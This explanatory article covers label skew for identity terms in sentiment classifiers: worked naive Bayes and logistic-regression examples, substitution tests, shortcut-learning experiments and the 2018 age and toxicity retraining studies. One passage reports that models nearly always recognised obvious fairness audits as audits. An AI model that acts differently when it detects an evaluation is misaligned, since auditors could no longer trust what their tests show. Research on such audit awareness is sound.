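# Label skew across identity terms in sentiment training data

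## Sentiment classifiers, identity terms and skewed labels

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text positive, negative or sometimes neutral; some versions return a score for how positive the text is. Most classifiers learn from labelled texts. If most of the texts that mention a social group are labelled negative, the classifier may treat the group's name itself as negative and rate a harmless sentence such as "I have a gay friend" more negatively.

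Companies run sentiment classifiers on product reviews and market surveys. Fetzer (2023), in *Trained AI models exhibit learned disability bias, IST researchers say*, describes a growing number of organisations that buy them as ready-made services, for purposes from health care to policymaking. Traders and economists apply them to company announcements and financial news. Political scientists use them to score tweets. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeats a study of 945 tweets about US Supreme Court cases, including one about a baker who refused to make a wedding cake for a gay couple. Such material is almost certain to include words for social groups.

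### Three kinds of classifier

The simplest sentiment classifiers, such as the free tools VADER and TextBlob, use a word list. Each word on the list has a fixed score, and the program combines the scores of the words it finds, with a few rules for things like negation. It does not learn from the texts its user has labelled, so a skew in those labels cannot affect its scores. If the word "blind" lowers a sentence's score, it does so because the list gives it a negative score.

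Other classifiers learn from word counts. The program records which words occur in each labelled text and works out how much weight to give each word when predicting the label. This kind of classifier learns only from these labelled texts, which are called the task data.

Developers first train a language model on large amounts of unlabelled text (pretraining). They then either train it further on labelled examples of one task (fine-tuning) or give it instructions in a prompt. The prompt can be very short. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses one stating that the model is a sentiment classifier and must answer with one of two words. A fine-tuned model can pick up an association with a group during either pretraining or fine-tuning, which makes the association's origin hard to determine.

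Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, compared word lists with pretrained models on 2,264 sentences of financial news. Three word lists got between 54% and 64% of the labels right. FinBERT-Tone, a model fine-tuned for finance, got 91.7%, and Qwen 2.5, a small general model, got 92.1% with only a prompt. Some fine-tuned models got close to 100%, but the two best had been trained on the same dataset used to test them.

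### Where the labels come from

Star ratings are a cheap source of sentiment labels because reviewers have already supplied them. Developers treat low ratings as negative and high ones as positive. Emoticons are cheaper still. A tweet with a smiling face counts as positive and one with a frown as negative, and the training tweets behind a well-known study of age bias were labelled this way. Paid annotators cost more. Sixteen people with expertise in finance labelled the financial sentences above, and Bisharat and Hean kept only the sentences on which all annotators agreed.

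Recently, models have been used in place of people to label training data. Suslov and Hashimoto (2026), in *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model*, had Google's Gemma 4 score 10,889 sentences from literary works, then trained five smaller models on the scores. They noticed that Gemma rated sentences about violence, death or crime too negatively, even where the surrounding story was hopeful. The labeller introduced this skew, which is tied to a topic, and nothing obvious prevents a similar skew tied to an identity group. Model-made labels can also be unstable. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier work in which minor changes to the prompt changed the labels.

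### Skewed, rare and unbalanced

An identity term is a word that names or signals a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim", "old" or "she". First names also count if readers associate them with a group. This section is about how classifiers handle texts that mention different groups, not how well they handle texts written by those groups.

The base rate is the share of a label in the whole dataset. Label skew is the gap between that share and the share among texts that contain a given term. For a dataset with two labels and a term *t*:

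skew(*t*) = share negative among texts containing *t* − share negative in the whole dataset

Invented counts make the difference plain.

| Texts | Total | Positive | Negative | Share negative | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 40% | – |
| Containing "old" | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 40% | 0 |
| Containing "gay" | 200 | 60 | 140 | 70% | +30 points |
| Containing "deaf" | 10 | 6 | 4 | 40% | 0 |

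Only "gay" has skewed labels. "Deaf" matches the base rate in its share of negative labels, but it appears in only ten texts, from which a classifier can learn little about the word. Ten texts are also too few to measure skew reliably. If labels were assigned at random at the base rate, seven or more of ten texts would be negative about one time in eighteen, while 140 or more of 200 would almost never be.

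Unequal classes are a separate problem because they affect every text, whoever is in it. The dataset in the table has more positive texts than negative ones, which biases a classifier towards "positive". The effect can be large. In the financial sentences, 61% of the labels are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would beat VADER, which scored 57%. Suslov and Hashimoto tested their models on a Hemingway novel in which 84.1% of the human scores were near neutral. A constant score of 5 had a lower average error (0.597) than any trained model, but it was not within a point of the human score for any of the 305 sentences that expressed clear feeling.

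Balancing the classes barely reduces the skew. Deleting 2,000 positive texts at random from the invented dataset brings the base rate to 50%. About 40 positive "gay" texts remain, along with the 140 negative ones, so 78% of the "gay" texts are negative and the skew falls only from 30 points to 28.

### The substitution test

Counts describe the data, so to see how a classifier treats an identity term, researchers swap the term and keep the rest of the sentence the same. For example, "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry" should get the same score, whatever the right score is, so any difference comes from the one word that changed. The test doesn't require labels or access to the classifier's internals.

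Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the general form of this test an invariance test, which checks that the output stays the same when something that should not matter is changed. They swapped people's names in tweets to airlines and found that predictions changed in 2.4% of cases for Microsoft's sentiment service, 9.1% for Amazon's and 15.1% for Google's. But some of their swaps replaced Jon with Sean, which hardly changes the group. Some of the differences a substitution test finds are noise unrelated to identity, so evidence of bias requires many pairs whose differences lean the same way.

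*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the best-known collection of such pairs, the Equity Evaluation Corpus. It has 8,640 English sentences from eleven templates, of which seven include an emotion word ("The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking") and four are neutral ("I saw my mom in the market"). Each sentence refers to a person by either a noun phrase, such as "my son" or "my daughter", or one of forty first names that earlier research had linked with African American or European American women and men.

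They included the corpus in a public competition as a second test set without disclosing its origin. Fifty teams submitted 219 systems, each of which scored tweets from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence, which is how positive the writer feels. A system counted as biased if its scores for one group were consistently higher across the pairs, using a significance threshold tightened to account for 438 comparisons. By that measure, 167 of the 219 systems showed gender bias and 186 showed race bias. Among the 36 that predicted valence, the task closest to ordinary sentiment classification, 31 showed gender bias and 33 showed race bias. Of those 33 systems, 29 gave lower scores to sentences with African American names.

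Among the systems that showed statistically significant differences, the average gap was 0.03 or less, though one pair reached 0.34. Even a small gap can be significant if it appears in nearly every pair, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open whether a gap of 0.03 matters in practice.

The researchers could not say where the gaps came from, since they did not know what resources most teams had used. Their own baseline learned only from single words in the competition's training tweets, and it too showed small gaps, so the task data must have held some skew. On race, however, the baseline's scores for the two groups differed by less than 0.002, and its valence scores favoured African American names, against the trend among the other systems. The tweets alone therefore probably don't explain why most systems leaned the other way.

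Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, ran a similar test for disability on four widely used sentiment tools: Google's commercial service and the free tools VADER, TextBlob and DistilBERT (a small pretrained model). They built 1,920 sentences by filling ten templates with clinical terms ("hearing loss"), everyday terms ("deaf", "blind"), words for people without disabilities and common adjectives, with a control set that mentions no group. Clinical terms lowered VADER's score by 0.25 on average, and everyday terms lowered TextBlob's by 0.21. Both lowered DistilBERT's, by 0.13 and 0.15 respectively. TextBlob scored "My neighbour is a tall person" at 0 and the same sentence with "blind" instead of "tall" at −0.5.

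Google's service showed much less bias than the headline finding of bias in every model suggests. Clinical terms lowered a sentence's score by 0.04 and everyday terms by 0.02, while common adjectives such as "new" and "big" lowered it by 0.05. Venkit and colleagues conclude that the models learn the bias in training, which cannot be quite right for VADER and TextBlob, since both work from word lists. "Loss", "disorder" and "depression" are presumably on VADER's list as negative words, so they lower the score in the name of a condition as they would anywhere else.

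Both studies are history by now. Few people would start a new project with the systems of 2018, and the newer tests of large language models give a mixed picture:

- Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, collected 1.9 billion data points from 16 open-weight models, with sentiment among the tasks. They swapped politicians, countries and companies. The name alone moved the outputs: Sweden did well and North Korea badly in sentences whose wording already settled the answer. Training models to follow instructions reduced the effect, and larger models showed more of it.
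- Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four prompted models on hate speech, with seven groups in 421 templates. Swapping the group changed the verdict in 0.9% of hateful templates for the steadiest model and 10.5% for the least steady. Two models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups.
- *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) reports that the performance of nine models on moral judgements varied with gender and pronoun alone.
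- Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction.

None of the four involves swapping ordinary identity terms in a sentiment task, so they are only indirect evidence about today's sentiment classifiers. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models nearly always recognised obvious audits as audits. Finding no bias on short template sentences may therefore mean less for a current model than it did for a system in 2018.

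### Sentiment is not toxicity

Much of the best evidence on identity terms comes from toxicity classifiers, which label a text as rude or abusive. This is largely because Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, offered a free toxicity service called Perspective API from 2017 and published datasets and papers alongside it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service. It will shut down at the end of December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw reported early on that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Sentiment classifiers also learn from labelled texts, using the same methods, so if skewed labels can teach a toxicity classifier to react to "gay", they can in principle teach a sentiment classifier to do so.

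Sentiment and toxicity labels measure different things, though. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. "My grandmother died and I miss her" is negative in sentiment but not toxic. A group that people mostly mention in sad contexts, such as illness or war, can therefore have sentiment labels that skew negative and ordinary toxicity labels. Similarly, a term that appears mostly in admiring texts can skew positive in sentiment data, but toxicity data has no label for praise.

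In the disability test, sentiment and toxicity models responded differently to the same sentences. The clinical terms lowered sentiment scores by 0.25 on VADER and 0.13 on DistilBERT, but raised the scores of two toxicity models by only 0.01. Everyday terms, including "mentally handicapped", raised the toxicity scores by 0.06 and 0.10. So a toxicity study can show that a mechanism exists, but the size of the effect and even which terms it affects need to be checked on sentiment data.

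Such gaps in sentiment scores have three competing explanations. The first is that a classifier learns to treat a group's name as negative when most of the task's training texts that mention it are labelled negative. The second is that the language model had already acquired the association in pretraining, from text that nobody had labelled for sentiment. The third is that the association is not spurious, because texts mentioning some groups really are negative more often and a classifier is right to use that fact.

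## How unequal counts become a learned association

If skewed labels are to blame, the counts in a dataset must affect the score of a harmless sentence. In the simplest learning classifiers, this happens in few enough steps to follow by hand.

In an invented set of 10,000 reviews, half are negative. Terms A and B, which could be any two identity terms, each occur in 100 reviews. Of those reviews, 80 are negative for A and 50 for B. Relative to the whole set, A therefore has a skew of +30 percentage points and B has none.

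### Naive Bayes

Naive Bayes weights each word by how much more often it occurs in negative texts than in positive ones. The word A occurs in 80 of the 5,000 negative reviews and 20 of the 5,000 positive ones. Before computing the weights, the program adds two imaginary reviews to each class, one with the word and one without. This add-one smoothing keeps a word that never occurs in one class from getting a probability of zero there.

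P(A | negative) = (80 + 1) / (5,000 + 2)

P(A | positive) = (20 + 1) / (5,000 + 2)

The weight is the natural logarithm of the first divided by the second, and the denominators cancel:

weight(A) = ln(81 / 21) = 1.35

weight(B) = ln(51 / 51) = 0

To score a text, the program adds up the weights of the words in it. It also adds a term for the base rate, which is zero here because the classes are equal in size. If the total is *s*, the predicted probability that the text is negative is 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

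If a neutral sentence mentions A and its other words are equally common in both classes, the total is 1.35, and the classifier gives a 79% chance that the sentence is negative. With B in place of A, it gives 50%. A substitution test would find a gap of 29 points between two sentences that express no feeling. The 79% is A's own 80%, pulled slightly towards 50% by the smoothing.

Collecting more data from the same source doesn't reduce the skew. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models a skew as the result of selective discarding. Someone assembling a dataset draws a text and, if it combines a certain word with a certain label, discards it with probability *r* and draws again. If texts containing the word were evenly split between the two labels to begin with, the share with the other label becomes 1 / (2 − *r*), regardless of the dataset's size. A's 80% corresponds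 to *r* = 0.75, equivalent to discarding three out of four positive reviews that mention A. With 100,000 reviews collected the same way, A would have about 800 negative reviews out of 1,000, and its weight would rise slightly, to 1.38.

### When another word takes the weight

Naive Bayes computes each word's weight without accounting for the other words that appear with it. Logistic regression also adds up word weights, but it sets them jointly so that the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A's weight then depends on the other words in the reviews that mention A.

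Let "awful" stand for the whole stock of plainly negative words, and suppose the reviews divide like this:

| Reviews | Negative | Positive | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with "awful" | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| All without "awful" | 3,200 | 4,800 | 40% |
| A, with "awful" | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| A, without "awful" | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| B, with "awful" | 36 | 8 | 82% |
| B, without "awful" | 14 | 42 | 25% |

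The totals for A and B are the same as before. At the best fit of a logistic regression, the predicted probabilities of "negative" for the reviews containing any given word add up to the number of those reviews that are negative. For A that number is 80. A model that uses only "awful" predicts 90% for 80 of A's reviews and 40% for the other 20, which adds up to 72 + 8 = 80. The total already matches without A, so A's weight is exactly zero. "Awful" gets a weight of 2.60, and a neutral sentence has a 40% predicted probability of being negative whether or not it mentions A.

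The classifier learns the opposite association for B, linking it to positive reviews even though B's labels match the base rate exactly. The same model would predict 44 × 0.9 + 56 × 0.4 = 62 negative reviews among those that mention B, but there are only 50. To close the gap, logistic regression gives B a weight of about −0.70, and a neutral sentence that mentions B scores 25% negative instead of 40%. This pattern could arise if reviewers used harsh words to describe the hardships of the people in a film while recommending the film.

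A skewed count is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a learned weight. But term A avoided a learned weight only because the example table was convenient, and this can fail in at least three ways.

The simplest reason a model learns to associate an identity term with negative sentiment is that the negative reviews contain no individual words that signal it. "I wanted my money back after ten minutes" is clearly negative, but no single word in it is. If none of the 100 reviews that mention identity term A contained "awful", A would be the only word the model could use to account for their labels. Its weight would be about 1.8, and a neutral sentence containing A would score 80% negative.

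Having few examples of a term has a similar effect. Suppose A occurred in only ten reviews, eight with "awful" (seven of them negative) and two without. A's weight would depend largely on the two reviews without "awful". Each has a 40% chance of being negative, so there is about a one-in-six chance that both are, in which case the weight would be around 1.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights that developers add to stop a model from fitting noise, can also shift weight onto A. The usual penalty is the sum of the squared weights. If A and "awful" always occurred together, a weight of 2 on "awful" alone would add 4 to the penalty, while a weight of 1 on each would add only 2 and give the same predictions, so the penalty favours splitting the weight between them. The effect is larger when reviewers use many different insults. Forty rare insults with a weight of 2 each would add 160, while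 a single weight of 2 on A, which occurs alongside all of them, would add 4. But the penalty also limits A's own weight, and a term that occurs in only a handful of reviews will have a weight close to zero.

### Why reading context is not enough

A neural language model can distinguish "awful" from "not awful at all", and nothing in its design prevents it from learning that the identity term A is irrelevant to sentiment. Whether it learns this depends on whether training ever penalises it for using A.

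For each example, training adjusts the model in proportion to the gap between its predicted probability and the right answer. Early on, before the model has learned much, A is a useful clue. Log loss, the usual measure of error, averages 0.69 for a model that predicts 50% every time. Predicting 80% negative for every review that mentions A lowers it to 0.50 on those reviews. Later the model learns to use the rest of the text, and the gaps shrink. The 20 positive reviews that mention A ought to correct the shortcut, but they are only 0.2% of the data, and most of them presumably contain praise strong enough to outweigh A. Once the model gives such a review a 95% chance of being positive, the correction is a tenth of what it would be at 50%.

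Neutral sentences that mention A would expose the problem, but a dataset of reviews has hardly any. The usual evaluation won't catch it either, because developers normally test a classifier on texts held back from the same dataset, where A is just as skewed and the association still helps predict the label. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule that works on data like its training data but fails where the association doesn't hold.

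Gardner and colleagues explain why models tend to learn the simpler rule. There are so many possible texts that a dataset almost never contains two that differ in just one word. The data therefore don't show whether changing that word would change the label, and many rules fit equally well. Learning algorithms tend to choose simple rules, and a rule that depends on a single word is among the simplest.

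The experiment closest to the worked example is about actors. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the sentiment of 24,862 film reviews, which they had cut down to two sentences each. They chose two actors arbitrarily and edited the reviews so that one name occurred only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. The planted names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, roughly 75 texts. At test time the researchers put each name into reviews of both kinds and measured how many the model got right:

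| Test reviews | Original name | Name tied to positive | Name tied to negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

Accuracy fell by 33 points on average when a test review contained a name linked in training to the opposite label. When names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified practically every such test review. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when each name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and only 80% of those had the matching label. Term A has the same 80–20 split but is ten times as frequent.

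Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the effect inside the model. They ran it with one name, then with another, and copied parts of the internal computation from the first run into the second to see which parts changed the answer. A few attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) in the last two layers accounted for most of the effect. They attended mainly to the name and pushed the output directly towards a label, independently of the rest of the sentence. Copying this one pathway for the name tied to negative reviews reproduced 57% of the accuracy lost on positive reviews and 69% of the accuracy gained on negative ones.

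Fine-tuning can also change how the model represents a word. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023), which covers both sentiment and toxicity classifiers, the representation of a spurious word becomes similar to those of words that express the label. The model then treats the two kinds of word alike and gives the spurious word a large weight.

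A model can learn a shortcut even if fine-tuning leaves its internal representations unchanged. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) kept the pretrained DistilBERT fixed and trained only a single layer on top of it, which amounts to logistic regression on the model's output. Their three main tasks were classifying book reviews as helpful or not, news stories by topic and film plots by genre; none involved sentiment. In each task, they created a misleading link between some feature of the text and the label, then reversed it at test time. After the reversal, a method that penalises any link whose strength differs between two halves of the training data scored between 6.9 and 58.1 points higher than ordinary training.

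The result was much the same whether the label determined the planted word, a hidden third factor influenced both, or the researchers had selected the texts unevenly. But on test data with the same skew as the training data, the method that avoided the shortcut scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower. A developer who picks the classifier that scores best on held-back data will therefore pick the one with the shortcut.

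### Short texts

In the naive Bayes example, A adds 1.35 to the total of any text it appears in. How much this changes the result depends on the other words. If a favourable review has three strongly positive words, each with a weight of −2, adding A raises its chance of being negative from 0.2% to 0.9%, and the label stays positive. If a short remark has one mildly positive word with a weight of −1, adding A raises that chance from 27% to 59%, and the label flips to negative.

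Gardner and colleagues tested the extreme case, a text of one word. They used models fine-tuned for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they picked the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to it in the training data and the 50 with the weakest, then gave the model one word at a time. On the larger dataset, the strongly linked words raised the predicted probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the weakly linked ones. Many of the strongly linked words, such as "for", "to" and "near", had only slightly skewed labels but occurred very often. On a dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2 percentage points.

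The template sentences in most substitution tests, such as "I saw my mom in the market", show a learned weight at nearly full strength. They will exaggerate its effect on a long product review, but are about right for tweets, headlines and survey answers. The two-sentence excerpts probably also made the actor names seem more influential than they would be in full reviews. Even with the original names, the model got only 77% right, so the excerpts often contained little other usable evidence.

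### Restaurant reviews and ambiance

An experiment on restaurant reviews shows that newer models with billions of parameters learn the same sort of shortcut as GPT-2. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to score the sentiment of a review from 0 to 4. They filtered the training data so that every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4 and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt listed the review's topics, such as "food, service", which made the link easier to find. In the test data they reversed the link, so reviews that mentioned ambiance had the lower scores. They averaged the results over at least ten training runs.

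The fine-tuned model learned to rely on ambiance, and it scored the reversed reviews less accurately than a model trained without the link. Telling it at test time that reviews on any topic could have any score made only a small difference. The paper takes its title from a change to the training prompts that worked better. The researchers added an instruction to use the shortcut, for example that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others, and left it out at test time. The best of six such instructions recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions about an irrelevant topic, such as shoe size, did much worse.

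This fits the account of training errors above. If the instruction alone makes the model give ambiance reviews high scores, those scores are already right during training, and no error remains to train a lasting habit into the model. Wichers and colleagues propose much the same explanation. They tested it and found that instructions that brought out the shortcut more strongly before fine-tuning protected the model better afterwards, with a correlation of 0.90.

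The set-up made the shortcut easy to learn, though. The prompt spelled out the topic, and the link had no exceptions, whereas a fifth of the reviews that mention A go against the trend. In a second version, the researchers tied high scores to food and left out the topic list. The instruction again beat the alternatives, so the list was not essential. The model must have linked sentiment to a subject that reviewers describe in many different words. A model could presumably learn a link to an identity group, which also goes by many names, in the same way.

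Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, reused the ambiance data on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 2,019 reviews and tested them on 4,279 that broke the link. They discarded runs in which the model failed to learn the shortcut, which left 123 of the 125 runs planned for the main comparison on the five smaller models. They then trained the models further to agree with their own answers. This weakened the shortcut in half of 173 runs, no better than chance. A model's own answers already contain the shortcut, so they provide little evidence against it.

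### UNMASK

The researchers planted the link themselves in all of these experiments except the single-word test. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for links already in the data and then checked whether classifiers used them. The classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, pretrained models from 2018 and 2019 that researchers still often fine-tune for classification.

The procedure has four steps:

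1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that is either true or false of a text.
2. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that go with a particular label, both in one part of the data and in a second part held back to confirm the result.
3. The researchers check whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
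4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, a second model checks the rewrite, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability moves.

The last step turns a correlation into a causal test. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept their correct label.

For natural language inference, the filter selected ten patterns, and BERT used nine of them. Word overlap had the biggest effect. When the two sentences shared more than two words, BERT was more likely to predict "follows from", and removing the overlap lowered the probability of that label by 15 points. RoBERTa used only six of the ten patterns. For the three that only BERT used, the effect on RoBERTa was under 3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both models learned from the same skewed data, so this is evidence that a skewed count is not enough for a model to learn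 an association.

Ravuru and Srivastava give another example that is less convincing. Of the ten patterns, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second had the strongest link to its label, but the test did not show that either model used it. Its odds ratio was 10, so the odds of the label were ten times as high with the pattern as without it, whereas Term A's odds ratio is about 4. Yet removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than for two of the patterns that the test showed BERT did use. The pattern occurred in only 1% of the relevant examples, so there were probably too few cases to reach significance.

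For toxicity, the dataset was CivilComments, with about 269,000 training comments. Six of the ten patterns that the filter selected contained names of religious, racial or sexual groups, although nobody had specified these terms in advance. Both classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, used all ten patterns. Removing sexual orientation terms lowered the predicted probability of "toxic" by 49 points for BERT and 48 for RoBERTa. Across the six identity patterns, the drops ranged from 43 to 52 points.

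Those figures are upper limits. When a comment matched several patterns, the rewrite removed them all, so a comment that contained both a group's name and "idiot" lost both. Removing derogatory words, the strongest pattern, had an effect of about 66 points, and the figures for the other patterns surely include some of that effect. A stricter test on BERT that removed one pattern and kept the rest still confirmed all six identity patterns. The classifiers' mistakes support the same conclusion. BERT classified 93% of all comments correctly, but only 59% of those in the worst combination of identity group and label. RoBERTa, which had resisted more of the shortcuts in the inference task, did slightly worse here, at 56%.

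UNMASK found no shortcuts for sentiment. It tested BERT on two sets of film reviews, and its filter selected ten patterns from each, with average odds ratios of about 5. BERT depended on none of the thirteen patterns that occurred often enough to test. Removing one changed the probability by less than 1 point on average. But all twenty patterns consisted of ordinary sentiment words, such as "stupid", "worst" and "superb". If a rewrite removes "stupid" but keeps the review just as scathing, a classifier that follows the meaning should not change its answer. No identity term was among the patterns, so the test did not show whether BERT relies on one. The filter would probably have missed term A too, because an odds ratio of 4 and an appearance in one review in a hundred would have ranked it below all ten patterns from the longer reviews.

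## The case that the task data is the cause

On this view, a classifier gives lower sentiment scores to texts that mention a group because of the labelled examples that mention it, and would stop if those examples were different. Researchers can test this by changing only the training texts that contain an identity term, such as "old", and retraining the same classifier. If the gap in scores between "old" and "young" shrinks, neither the classifier's design nor any pretraining can explain the change, because both stayed the same. Any remaining gap may have another source.

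The experiments with actors and restaurant reviews did something similar, but the researchers had added those links themselves and made most of them perfect. It is less clear whether the messier skews in ordinary data are strong enough to matter for real identity terms. Two experiments published in 2018 studied existing skews, one in sentiment data and one in toxicity data.

### "Old" and "young" in fifteen sentiment tools

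In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) first measured how existing tools treat age. They collected 4,151 posts and 64,283 comments from a community of older bloggers, where contributors often challenge negative views of ageing. From a sample, they kept 121 sentences in which "old" describes people or ageing, leaving out any with complicated grammar or a mention of youth. They replaced "old", "older" and "oldest" with "young", "younger" and "youngest" and ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools, recording each output as negative, neutral or positive.

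The tools were 66% more likely to score a sentence as positive when it contained "young" instead of "old" (95% confidence interval: 30% to 111%). The likelihood of a negative score did not differ significantly. For example, a sentence about a man standing a few feet from the tide line as the tide goes out got a less positive rating when the man was old. Some swaps are not fair comparisons, since replacing "old" with "young" in "Old age is worth waiting for" produces a sentence that doesn't make sense. But the researchers got similar results with 558 sentences they wrote themselves.

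The 66% is weak evidence about training data, though. It comes from a regression that compares positive outputs with neutral ones and allows the effect of "young" to differ between kinds of tool. Strictly, it is the effect for word-list tools whose makers had validated them on something other than social media. For the tools that Díaz and colleagues class as learning from labelled texts, the regression multiplies the effect by 0.59. Since 1.66 × 0.59 = 0.98, those tools gave "young" practically no advantage in positive scores. When the 15 tools were analysed individually, four significantly favoured "young" in this way, and three of the four were word lists. One of those word lists, EmoLex, has no training labels, yet it was 3.18 times as likely to give a positive score to the "young" version.

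### Retraining with and without the age tweets

To test this directly, the researchers needed training data they could alter. They chose the tweets used to train Sentiment140, one of the 15 tools, because the data were public. The dataset contains more than a million tweets, labeled by their emoticons. Sentiment140 had shown no significant age gap in the first test, though its scores differed in the usual direction.

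Their own classifier was a logistic regression on word counts, the type worked through in the last section, with two labels, neither of them neutral. They trained it on three versions of the data: all the tweets, only the 13,781 that contain "old" or "young", and all the others. They tested it on 169 sentences from the same blogs, each paired with a "young" copy.

| Training tweets | Mean probability of positive, "young" | Mean probability of positive, "old" | Difference | p-value | Rise in positive results with "young" |
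|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5867 | 0.5196 | 0.0671 | 0.0027 | 13.61% |
| Only those with "old" or "young" | 0.5161 | 0.4492 | 0.0669 | 0.0028 | 24.26% |
| All except those | 0.5671 | 0.5608 | 0.0063 | 0.7796 | 1.18% |

The percentages in the last column correspond to 23, 41 and 2 of the 169 pairs. (The paper's caption gives the first as 13.26%, which matches no whole number of sentences and must be a slip.)

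About one tweet in a hundred was therefore enough to produce the same average gap as the whole dataset. The second classifier changed its label for more sentences because its average scores were closer to 0.5, the border between negative and positive, where a small change in score can change the label.

The third classifier also gives a rough idea of how much each word contributes to the bias. Compared with it, the classifier trained on everything scored the "young" sentences 0.020 higher and the "old" ones 0.041 lower. So about two thirds of the bias comes from lower scores for "old", and the rest comes from higher scores for "young".

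The learned weights behind this need not be large. Adding a weight to a text's total changes the predicted probability by at most a quarter of that weight, so a mean gap of 0.067 requires the weights of "young" and "old" to differ by at least 0.27. By comparison, Term A had a weight of 1.35 in the invented reviews.

The p-values are somewhat suspect. Díaz and colleagues describe a paired test, which measures the difference within each pair of sentences, but the confidence intervals for all three classifiers are 0.088 wide. The third classifier gave both versions of a sentence the same label in 167 of 169 cases, and presumably nearly the same score, so a paired interval should be much narrower. The figures look as if they came from treating the "old" and "young" sentences as unrelated samples. A properly paired test would probably have given much stronger evidence for the first two gaps. It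 might even have found the third gap significant, though the gap would be the same size.

A more serious problem is that the experiment's design nearly guaranteed the third result. The researchers used the software library scikit-learn, whose standard word counter completely ignores words that did not occur in the training texts, according to the library's documentation (*Feature extraction*). If neither "old" nor "young" appears in those texts, swapping one for the other doesn't change the classifier's input, so the classifier has almost no way to be biased about them. Surprisingly, some gap remained, most likely because some forms of the words, perhaps "older" and "younger", survived the filter.

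The gap in the first two classifiers was not built in, since nothing about logistic regression makes "old" score worse than "young" and nobody chose the labels with age in mind. A tweet such as "feeling so old today" with a sad face really is negative, and a classifier that counts words will carry some of that negativity over to a neutral sentence about an old man. Díaz and colleagues note that Twitter's users are mostly younger people, but that older people can absorb the same negative attitudes about age.

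The researchers don't report how many tweets with "old" had a negative label, so the size of the skew is unknown. The classifier trained on the age tweets gave lower scores overall, and from this they infer that those tweets were more negative than the rest.

Deleting the tweets also changes both the skew in a word's labels and whether the classifier was trained on the word at all. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to keep the word in the data and change the balance of its labels.

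### Adding harmless texts to a toxicity dataset

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied label skew in toxicity data in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. The researchers, who worked at Jigsaw, used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not. The researchers suspected that label skew caused the high toxicity scores for "I am a gay man", since "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

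They kept every comment and added non-toxic texts. For each of the terms with the most disproportionate labels, they calculated how many non-toxic examples would lower the term's toxic share to the rate in the whole dataset. Suppose that 10% of all comments are toxic, but a term appears in 60 toxic comments and 140 non-toxic ones. For the 60 toxic comments to make up 10% of the term's examples, 540 must be non-toxic, so the term needs 400 more.

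The researchers did this calculation separately for each band of text length because toxic comments tend to be short and their classifier was sensitive to length. If all the new texts had been long, the classifier could have kept treating "gay" as toxic in short ones.

The researchers took the new texts from Wikipedia articles because they assumed that published encyclopaedia prose is not abusive. A check of 1,000 texts found that 99.5% were non-toxic. In total, the researchers added 4,620 texts, equal to 3.6% of the original dataset.

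The classifier was a convolutional neural network, which picks out patterns in short runs of neighbouring words. The team trained it on the original comments, on the balanced dataset and, as a control, on the original comments plus 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles. The random texts were roughly as long as the balancing ones, according to Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias Analysis*, the notes that accompany the team's code. Training involves some chance, so the team trained each version ten times.

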